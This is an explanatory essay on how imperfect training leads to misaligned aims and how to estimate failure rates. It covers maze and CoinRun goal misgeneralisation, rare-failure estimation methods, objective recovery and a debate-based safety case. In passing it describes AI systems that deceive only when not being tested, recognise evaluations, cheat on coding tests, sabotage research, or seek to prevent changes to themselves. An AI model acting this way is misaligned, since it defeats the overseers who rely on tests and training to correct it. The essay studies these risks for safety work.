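Statistics offers a way to measure part of this pattern. Suppose that an experimenter runs a mouse many times in the same maze, and scores each run 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the proportion of runs that succeed, the average squared error is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, the squared error of the mouse's average result. The second is the variance, how much its results differ from one run to the next. Now suppose there are ten mazes, and in one of them the cheese is away from the corner.

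| Mouse | Success rate | Average error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-seeker | 100% in nine mazes, 0% in one | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 90% in every maze | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

When each run can only pass or fail, the last column is the chance that the mouse would succeed if the experimenter picked one of its failures at random and ran the same maze again. The clumsy mouse will usually succeed on the second attempt, but the corner-seeker never will.

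### Errors in language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this share for language models by giving them each question at least 30 times. They used multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software problems with automatic tests for the repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these date from the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

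On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. Across the tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning or actions. These questions were also harder, so difficulty alone might have caused the trend. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half.

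*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts may vary more because, on many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning could justify more of the possible answers than a short one. This would happen whichever model made the attempts. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it controls for the question but not for which answers a chain of a given length can support.

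The effect of model size was less consistent. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, variance became a smaller share of the error as the models grew. On the hardest questions, bias fell about as fast as on the others, but variance fell much more slowly. Variance therefore tended to become a larger share of the error, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

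The clearest effect of model size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They then let each transformer take 2,048 steps by itself and measured how far from the lowest point it ended. Increasing the size of the transformers reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

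The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. Averaging several answers to the same question is a partial remedy. With o4-mini, it reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works less well for a system that acts in the world, because such a system usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

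### Does bias mean a wrong goal?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a system can be biased because it lacks an ability, not because it is inclined towards something else. The smallest transformers in the artificial task had no rival goal, but they had high bias because they couldn't follow the path.

The same confusion can arise with the mice. A third mouse might go for the cheese but be unable to plan more than 20 moves ahead. If the cheese is 30 moves away in one of the ten mazes, this mouse fails every time in that maze and succeeds in the others, so its bias and variance are the same as the corner-seeker's. To tell the two mice apart, the experimenter has to look at where each one goes when it fails.

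Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that the distinction confused him, since a lack of ability can cause a behavioral tendency. His point is fair if we only want to predict what the system will do in the situations tested, but the cause matters for predicting what will happen as the system improves. Better planning would correct the short-sighted mouse's behavior but only help the corner-seeker reach the corner faster.

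The critique also points out that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the size of either the variance or the bias. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and argues that the high share of variance should not reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies of it and over time. This is true of errors that come from variance, but an average squared bias of 0.000001 could come from a complete and consistent failure in one situation in a million, which might be the situation that matters most.

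They also disagree about deception. According to the critique, the paper basically assumes away the possibility of a deceptive system. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its designers don't want. But it would do so only in situations where it stops pretending. In a test where it behaves as intended, only its accidental mistakes can be measured. Likewise, a mouse that seeks corners shows no bias if the cheese is in the corner of every test maze.

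High variance doesn't prove that a system lacks a consistent aim either. One commenter on the critique noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so an expert player would look inconsistent by this measure. Someone responding on behalf of the paper conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what it measured, which was whether a model's errors agree across repeated attempts. The result is useful for deciding whether a second attempt would help, but it is weak evidence about goals.

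### Blurred objectives and helpful mistakes

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a system that searches for good actions can have the wrong internal objective without having learned a simple proxy. One is approximate alignment, in which the network can't represent the intended objective exactly, so the system's objective is only roughly the intended one. A network with more capacity can represent the objective better, but they warn that it is also more likely to develop an internal search.

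The approximation does more harm the harder the system searches. Suppose that its estimate of each plan's value is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest overestimate will average about 0.15 among ten plans and about 0.49 among a million. If the plans' true values are similar, a thorough search will pick one mainly because the system overestimates it. Repeating the search won't help if the estimates stay fixed, because it will pick the same plan again. An approximate objective may therefore cause only small mistakes in a weak system but act like a wrong aim in a strong one, as in Christiano's example of the predicted preferences.

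In suboptimality alignment, a system has the wrong objective but behaves well because of its own errors or limitations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it later learns that cleaning only moves the dirt, it will stop. In a version they consider more realistic, a system has a simple strategy and a complicated strategy for its objective, and only the first happens to be what the designers want. The system behaves well until it has run for long enough to discover the complicated strategy.

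This reverses the usual relationship between competence and safety, because the cleaning robot, unlike the clumsy mouse, gets worse as it learns more. Its score doesn't reveal the problem, since its false belief could lead it to clean as well as any robot can, with no residual loss. If the robot discovers its mistake during training, it will start to lose reward, and training may then correct its objective. If it discovers the mistake in use, its objective won't be corrected unless training continues. This is a possibility with a clear mechanism, but nobody has shown how often real training produces such systems.

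### Does training correct skill more reliably than aims?

One argument for expecting malign failures is that training improves skill more reliably than it teaches the intended aim. Reasoning and planning help on nearly every task, so nearly every training example, even a badly designed one, strengthens them. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would still learn a great deal. The intended aim, however, lowers the loss only in distinguishing cases. Finding shorter routes increases the mouse's reward in almost every maze, but preferring cheese to the corner increases it only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

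A capable system can also correct its own skills after training. Suppose it has learned the false rule that logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. It uses the rule to design a bridge, sees that its simulation gives absurd results, and finds the error. A slightly wrong aim wouldn't get corrected this way, because no simulation result can show that an aim is wrong. People are similar in some ways. Someone whose heart races in an exam may learn to calm down, because panic gets in the way of what they want. But few people think their enjoyment of sex with contraception is a fault to correct, even though people evolved to enjoy sex because it led to children.

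A system could correct its aim if it already wanted to have the aim its designers intended. Training would first have to produce that desire and make it strong enough to override its other desires.

The experiments with mice and CoinRun agents support the argument. The CoinRun agents stayed competent in new levels while pursuing the wrong goal, and Elliott and colleagues' mice learned efficient routes to the corner before they learned to go to the cheese. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, transformers trained on an artificial task learned the target before they learned to reach it reliably. This appears to be the opposite result, but every training step in that task came from a program moving towards the one target, and no simple rival goal fitted the data. The results are compatible if the outcome depends on how many training cases distinguish the intended aim from its rivals.

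So the real contrast is between what training examples often require and what they rarely require. Training can neglect a skill as easily as an aim if few examples require it. Levine, for example, imagines a tool that proves inequalities but is unreliable when a denominator is zero. Training may also constantly reinforce an aim that affects nearly every task, as perhaps following the user's instructions does. OpenAI saw improvement on most of its chat tests after reinforcement learning without any safety examples, which is at least consistent with this.

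A commenter defending *The Hot Mess of AI* argued that its results are evidence against the view that skill carries over to new situations better than aims do. If that view is right, a capable system should fail by competently pursuing the wrong thing, so its failures should be consistent, but the paper found high variance on hard tasks. The inference is reasonable, but most of the tasks were poor tests of that prediction. A science question has the same correct answer whether a model's aim is to help the user or only to get a high score, so a wrong aim would cause few errors of any kind there. A better test would count consistent errors in situations where a plausible rival goal would lead to a different answer.

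### Comparing the idealisations

The effect of a training shortfall depends largely on where it occurs. Missing data and residual loss can change a system's aim mainly when they affect cases where the intended aim and other possible aims lead to different behavior. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent errors in the feedback as a separate source of bias, which comes from the training objective itself rather than the system's departure from it. They worry that this bias will make up most of the remaining error as more capable models reduce the rest.

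Ending training can matter even if it doesn't change the system. Mistakes and wrong aims then go uncorrected, and a deceptive system no longer has a reason to behave well. Hubinger and colleagues add that training indefinitely doesn't fully solve this, because such a system could look for a way to prevent further changes to itself.

| Idealisation | What happens when it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
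| Full coverage | Shifts the aim if distinguishing cases are missing. Other gaps mostly add mistakes. | Strong in mazes and CoinRun. Suggestive in language models, where other things changed too. |
| No residual loss | Can shift the aim if the loss is concentrated in distinguishing cases. Otherwise adds mistakes. | A theorem shows that it is possible, and maze experiments show that it happens. No language-model study has isolated it. |
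| Correct feedback | Random errors add noise. Consistent errors reward the wrong behaviour and can shift the aim. | Strong that optimisation exploits flawed rewards. Weaker that this changes a system's aim more broadly. |
| Enough capacity | Adds mistakes and can blur the aim, which matters more if the system searches hard. | Strong that larger models make fewer errors. The blurred aim rests on argument. |
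| Full exploration | Can preserve a proxy, because the system never finds the reward that would correct it. | A plausible mechanism with little direct testing of its effect on aims. |
| Continued training | Leaves mistakes and wrong aims uncorrected, and may let a deceptive system act on its own goal. | Argument only for deception. |

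## How can the size of the gap be estimated?

To judge how far a particular system has gone wrong, designers need to estimate the approximation gap, which is the difference in behaviour between that system and the one ideal training would produce. They can't measure it directly because nobody has the ideal system to compare with. But if the ideal system would have zero regret in every case, the performance lost to the gap equals the real system's regret in use, which designers can estimate or bound with several kinds of evidence. The training score is the easiest to get. Other methods require special tests, access to the model's internal probabilities, or records of real use.

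### Regret in training

Let p(θ) be the frequency of a case θ in training and q(θ) its frequency in use. Suppose that no case is more than w times as frequent in use as in training, so q(θ) ≤ w × p(θ) for every θ. Regret is never negative, so replacing q(θ) with w × p(θ) can only make the total larger:

regret in use = Σ q(θ) G(π; θ) ≤ w × Σ p(θ) G(π; θ) = w × regret in training

Suppose that mazes with the cheese away from the corner make up 0.1 per cent of training and 50 per cent of use, and that nothing else changes. Then w is 500, and a training regret of 0.001 allows a regret of up to 0.5 in use. A mouse that always runs to the corner reaches this limit, because it loses a reward of 1 whenever the cheese is away from the corner and nothing otherwise. A mouse that gets lost in one maze in a thousand, wherever the cheese is, has the same training regret and therefore the same bound, but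 its regret in use is still 0.001.

When returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is useful only if training regret is below 1/w. In the earlier example for the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, distinguishing mazes made up 1 per cent of training and 90 per cent of use, so w is 90. The permitted training regret of 0.02 gives a limit of 1.8, which is above the maximum possible regret of 1. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 in use would require training regret below about 0.0006.

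The ratio also has to hold for each individual case, not just for broad kinds of case. Suppose the cheese is in the bottom-right corner in one training maze in a million, but in one maze in ten during use. Then w is 100,000, however common the other distinguishing mazes were in training. If a case occurs in use but never in training, no finite w exists and training regret provides no bound. Designers also have to know the best achievable return, which was hard to estimate even in some of the maze experiments, and forecast how often each case will occur after release.

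### A flawed reward

The frequency-ratio bound assumes that the reward is correct. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a bound for designers who train on a reward that only approximates what they want. They call this reward a proxy, and they compare the trained policy with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The designers first measure the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. If r is positive, then

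true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are improvements in average reward over the reference policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the ratio of how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the trained policy to how often it occurs under the reference policy. It equals the average of this ratio over the trained policy's behaviour, minus one.

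If r is 0.9, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations. With the same r and proxy gain, the guaranteed gain is zero when χ² is about 5.3, and above that the true reward may have fallen. If the trained policy spends half its time in situations that took up 0.1 per cent of the reference policy's time, χ² is about 249. The proxy reward would then have to rise by almost seven standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement in the true reward. If the trained policy enters a situation that the reference policy never enters, the bound doesn't apply.

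In one experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy controlled a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward favoured shorter commutes, and the proxy was average speed, which goes with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. When they trained a policy on speed alone, its cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. Its true reward, in thousands, was −57.38, compared with −2.28 for the human-like reference policy. When they penalised the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, the true reward rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward.

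The divergence has to measure differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave patients slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure of the difference in choices alone can provide such a bound. Measuring choices alone is equivalent to measuring situations as well for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but the two measures can be very different for an agent that takes many steps.

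The method requires reliable measurements of the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, and it accounts only for errors in the reward. The mouse's reward is correct, so r is 1 and the proxy gain equals the true gain, but only in the mazes where the designers measured the gain.

### Tests that separate two objectives

Designers who suspect a particular proxy objective can test for it directly. They build distinguishing cases and record separately how often the system does what each objective requires. If distinguishing cases make up a share q of use, and the system's average regret is d in those cases and c in the others, then

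regret in use = q × d + (1 − q) × c

Suppose a mouse runs through 200 mazes with the cheese away from the corner. It reaches the cheese in 30, goes to the corner in 160 and gets lost in 10, so d, the share of these mazes in which it fails, is 0.85. If it also fails in 2 per cent of ordinary mazes, and half the mazes it meets in use are distinguishing, its regret in use is about 0.44. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which reflects sampling error in the test, extends less than 0.03 either side of that estimate.

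The separate scores also help to identify the cause, since 160 of the mouse's 170 failures ended in the corner.

A corner-seeker can still do well in some distinguishing mazes, so those mazes aren't good tests. If there are two equally short routes to the corner and the cheese is on one of them, a corner-seeker may find it by luck. A clearer test uses mazes in which every short route to the corner misses the cheese.

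OpenAI applied a similar idea with coding problems that its models could pass only by cheating. Some require an impossibly fast or short program, and another requires predictive accuracy that no honest solution can reach. The pass rate therefore measures performance on the proxy objective, passing by any means, rather than on the intended objective. A model that doesn't pass may have told the user that the task is impossible, or it may have tried to cheat and failed, so an evaluator would need to score honest reports separately.

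These tests find only the proxies designers have thought of. If the cheese is on a yellow tile in all 200 test mazes, a mouse that seeks yellow tiles gets a perfect score. The result may also fail to carry over to less similar cases, as happened in OpenAI's study of documents about good and bad AIs. If a model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, the estimate of d will be too low.

### Counting failures

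An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for can sample the system's behaviour and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

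*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples from published evaluations. In one study, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly never misgraded in 2,800 trials, which puts the upper bound on its misgrading rate at about 0.11 per cent. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a rate of 0.0 per cent for attempts to get around an automatic review, which readers can interpret only if they know the number of trials. For the earlier o1 model, OpenAI ran a deception monitor on responses to 100,000 artificial prompts. It flagged 0.17 per cent of them, or about 170 responses, which is enough to estimate the flagged rate to within about 15 per cent of its value.

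*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that models with near-perfect scores can differ greatly in reliability. In a million uses, a system that is 99.9 per cent reliable fails 1,000 times, while one that is 99.999 per cent reliable fails 10 times. An evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to establish that a system is 99.999 per cent reliable.

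The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator takes 100 responses to each of 30 prompts and finds no failures, but whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the prompt. The evaluator has effectively tested only 30 cases, and up to 9.5 per cent of prompts could still cause failures. But taking only one response per prompt can miss failures that depend on chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B responded once to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

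A record with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the mixture of cases in the trials. If 0.1 per cent of mazes are distinguishing, a sample of 3,000 contains three of them on average, but about one sample in twenty contains none. A mouse that always runs to the corner would get through a sample with none without failing. If half the mazes in use are distinguishing, w is again 500, and an upper bound of 0.1 per cent in the trials becomes 50 per cent in use. If the evaluator notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

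### Estimating rare failures

Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 directly can take hundreds of thousands of trials. Importance sampling needs fewer, because the evaluator samples from another model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. The estimate is the average, over all the samples, of

h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the response x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the model under test would produce x, and q(x) is the probability that the other model would. Suppose that the model under test fails once in 10,000 responses and the other model once in 10, with every failure 1,000 times as likely in the second. A sample of 500 responses from the second model contains about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 responses from the model under test, the evaluator would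 see no failures about 95 per cent of the time.

Angell and colleagues make the second model by steering the first, which means adding a vector to its internal activations that shifts it towards harmful answers. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what counts as a failure. The steered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never makes the original's mistakes, most estimates will be too low.

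Reichherzer and colleagues instead create a failure-prone model by reversing safety training. At each step, they calculate how fine-tuning changed the logarithm of each next token's probability, and push the probabilities the other way:

log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the base model, and higher values usually make failures more common. Over some range, the logarithm of the failure rate is nearly linear in α. The researchers therefore measure the rate and the slope at a single high value of α and extend the line back to −1 to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. They calculate the slope from the same failures, using the rate at which each one's probability changes with α.

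In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything through its running time. Two thousand trials of the fine-tuned model typically produced no failures. At an α of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 trials failed, or 12 per cent. If each unit of α multiplied the failure rate by five, going back 5.5 units to the fine-tuned model would give a rate of about 1.7 in 100,000. A factor of four would give about 5.9 in 100,000, so a moderate error in the slope can change the estimate more than threefold. Even so, 37 of the paper's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. For the Qwen3-8B models, about 1,000 labelled trials were enough to estimate rates down to about one in 100,000.

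Extrapolation can miss a failure that the amplified model doesn't share. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* applies a related method to a smaller Qwen model, and a commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose the model under test occasionally calls someone a "buffoon", while the unsafe model mixed with it tends to use "numbskull". Adding more of the unsafe model makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so a line fitted to the results can greatly underestimate how often the original model insults people. Reichherzer and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own tests. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far off for longer functions that could fail in several.

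Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically shift sampling toward unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activity.

#### Rare inputs

A failure can also be rare because the input that causes it is rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) mention goal misgeneralisation as one reason to study such cases, since an event that is very rare in training may become common in use. They gave small transformers random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton established these by running each model on about 4 billion inputs, but limited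 each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct the estimate for the search. Activation extrapolation can make an estimate without finding such an input. Its better version splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both improved on ordinary sampling.

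The second approach, activation extrapolation, may still be necessary for failures that nobody can trigger on purpose. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A search would also fail to find the trigger for a deceptive system that waited for the factors of RSA-2048. Activation extrapolation is still far from detecting such a system, however. The experiments used models with at most four layers, inputs with independently chosen tokens, and outputs of one token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that two uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so recombining them can bias the estimate.

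#### From a small evaluation to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use an evaluation to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to elicit an unwanted behaviour. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. In effect, they assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

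For example, suppose that the worst of 100 queries elicits the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000, so the worst query will produce the behaviour about 0.2 per cent and 1.7 per cent of the time, respectively.

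When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. But the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The researchers also forecast how system prompts would affect a model's choice of power-seeking and other misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, rising to 14 on questions where no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative.

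Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Even if they do, a small evaluation may miss the failures that matter. If one query in 50,000 triggers an entirely different behavior, a sample of 900 will probably include no such queries, and the ten highest scores will reflect only the ordinary failures.

Most of their experiments also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues were able to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They took 309 of their harmful requests and had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each. Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Estimates from 30 per cent of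 the paraphrases reliably predicted the worst cases among the rest. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so the rest were mostly new wordings of requests already in the 30 per cent.

### Recovering the objective

Designers could also try to infer the learned objective and compare it with the intended one. Inverse reinforcement learning does the first part. For a language model trained with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model, it only requires rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy. If a response y had probability π₀(y) before this training and has probability π(y) after it, the reward for which the trained model would be optimal is

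r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, a flattering response and an honest response to the same prompt each had a probability of 1 per cent. After training, the flattering response has a probability of 20 per cent and the honest one 0.1 per cent. The model behaves as if flattery earned 0.53 more reward than honesty. If the designers meant honesty to earn more, they have found a discrepancy. But this calculation assigns a reward to any behaviour, including plain mistakes, and it provides no information about prompts nobody has tried.

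One simple measure of the distance between two objectives is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their rewards over some set of situations. It is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant, and 1 for exact opposites. For example, in mazes with 100 squares, one reward could be for being on the cheese's square and the other for being in the corner, with every square weighted equally. If the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1 per cent of mazes, the distance is about 0.02. If it is away from the corner in half of them, the distance is about 0.50. A small distance over the training cases therefore does not rule out a large one when the system is in use.

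Obj-Disco, a method from Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describes the reward in plain language. It requires the reward signal and copies of the model saved during training. First it finds the prompts where the current description predicts the reward worst. Then a language model looks at how the responses to those prompts changed during training and proposes objectives, such as being concise. The program keeps the one that most reduces the error, provided that other models can score it consistently and that it follows a regular trend over training. It repeats this until it has a set number of objectives, each with a weight. The measure of error is

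√(average of (actual reward − predicted reward)²)

over responses from all the saved copies. With several open-source reward models, the resulting lists captured more than 90 per cent of the reward's behaviour. In one case, the method also revealed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts.

Comparing predicted rewards with actual ones could expose a reward that encourages something the designers didn't intend. But averaging the error over many responses can hide rare errors. If the prediction is wrong by 1 on 0.1 per cent of responses and perfect otherwise, the root-mean-square error is only about 0.03. The predictions are also fitted to the reward, not to the goal the model learned from it. If a mouse is trained with the cheese always in the corner, "reaches the cheese" and "reaches the corner" fit the rewards equally well. The local learning coefficient can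 show that a network has moved to a more complex solution, but not what goal the network has learned.

### Replaying real use

If designers test a system on the cases it will handle in use, they don't have to adjust for how those cases differ from training. OpenAI's production deception test comes close to doing this. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, have the new model regenerate the final reply, and use another model to check its reasoning for deception. Because the conversations come from real users, the new model may also be less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

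OpenAI selected these conversations because they reliably led to deception, so the failure rate on them isn't the rate in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary rate, an evaluator would need to know how common such conversations are. If a model deceives in 20 per cent of them and they make up one conversation in 10,000, they contribute two deceptive replies per 100,000 conversations. The evaluator would also have to add the failures in all other conversations, which they could estimate from a random sample.

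Past conversations may not resemble future ones. Jones and colleagues note that users may find new uses for a more capable model, and that people who want to misuse it may adapt to its defences. A rewritten final reply doesn't show what the user would have said next, or what an agent would have done in the next fifty steps. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user's replies to cover longer conversations, but the estimate would then depend on how good the simulation is. A small trial release avoids this problem and gives developers recent data, but only about the people and tasks in the trial.

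### One system, several estimates

Suppose a company trains an agent to decide refund claims. The agent should pay only valid claims, and earns a reward of 1 for each correct decision. In training, nearly every valid claim has a receipt and nearly every invalid one does not. In only 0.1 per cent of claims, a valid claim lacks a receipt or an invalid claim has one, for example because the receipt is forged. The agent follows the receipt in 80 per cent of these claims, and so decides them wrongly. In the rest of the training claims, it makes a random mistake in one claim per thousand. Its training regret is therefore 0.0018 per claim.

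After release, people learn to forge receipts, and the distinguishing claims rise to 10 per cent. The agent now gets about 8.1 per cent of all claims wrong. Suppose the company had tried to estimate this figure before release.

| Method | Evidence | Estimated regret in use |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency ratio | Training regret of 0.0018, with w forecast at 100 | At most 18% |
| Failure count | 5 failures in 3,000 claims like those in training | 0.17%, or at most 0.35% |
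| Separating test | Wrong in 160 of 200 distinguishing claims, and 10% of claims forecast to be distinguishing | 8.1% |
| Trial release | 34 failures in 2,000 claims, when 2% were distinguishing | 1.7% |

The failure count is accurate for claims like those in training, but far too low for the claims that come later. The frequency ratio gives a valid upper limit, but it is more than twice the real figure. The separating test gives the right answer, but only because the company thought of receipts as a possible proxy and correctly forecast the amount of forgery. If the company had forecast 1 per cent forgery, the test would have given an estimate of 0.9 per cent, and the frequency-ratio limit would have been 1.8 per cent, which is below the real regret.

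Forecasting from the worst claims would depend partly on luck, because a sample of 1,000 claims like those in training has a 37 per cent chance of containing no distinguishing claim. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from the agent's random mistakes, and the forecast could miss that some claims fool the agent most of the time. Recovering the reward wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the reward was correct throughout.

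The company could combine the separating test with the trial release. The test shows that the agent is wrong on about 80 per cent of distinguishing claims, and the trial shows how common those claims are now. As forgery increases, the company can update its estimate by putting the new share of distinguishing claims into the formula. It doesn't need to test the agent again as long as the new forgeries fool the agent about as often as those in the test.

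## What can be guaranteed when training is only approximate?

A proof that the best possible system is aligned doesn't show that an almost optimal one is aligned too. For example, the corner-seeking mouse can be almost optimal when few mazes distinguish its goal from the intended one. An argument applies to imperfect training only if it limits how badly a system can behave when its score is a given distance from the best. The minimax-regret theorem for the mazes gives such a limit, but it assumes correct rewards, and people can't always judge a very capable system's work correctly.

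*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument of this form for work that people can't easily check. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular use. This one, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and is slightly better at it than people are. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

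### Debate

In a debate, one AI proposes an answer, another tries to find flaws in it, and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose the first AI has written a large change to some software. The second claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. They argue about smaller and smaller steps until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the whole change. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers, is the winning strategy.

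A dishonest debater can exploit the fact that the judge examines only one line of argument. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, even though nobody can find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither can say which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments with debate.

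*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this problem. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as the prover can't find it either. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know which range contains one, so it can't reliably pick out the large error.

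### Four claims

The safety case rests on four claims, and fails if any one of them is false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. | A proof that suitable strategies exist, signs that training has levelled off, and an exploration guarantee | The exploration guarantee, and a proof that ordinary training finds the equilibrium |
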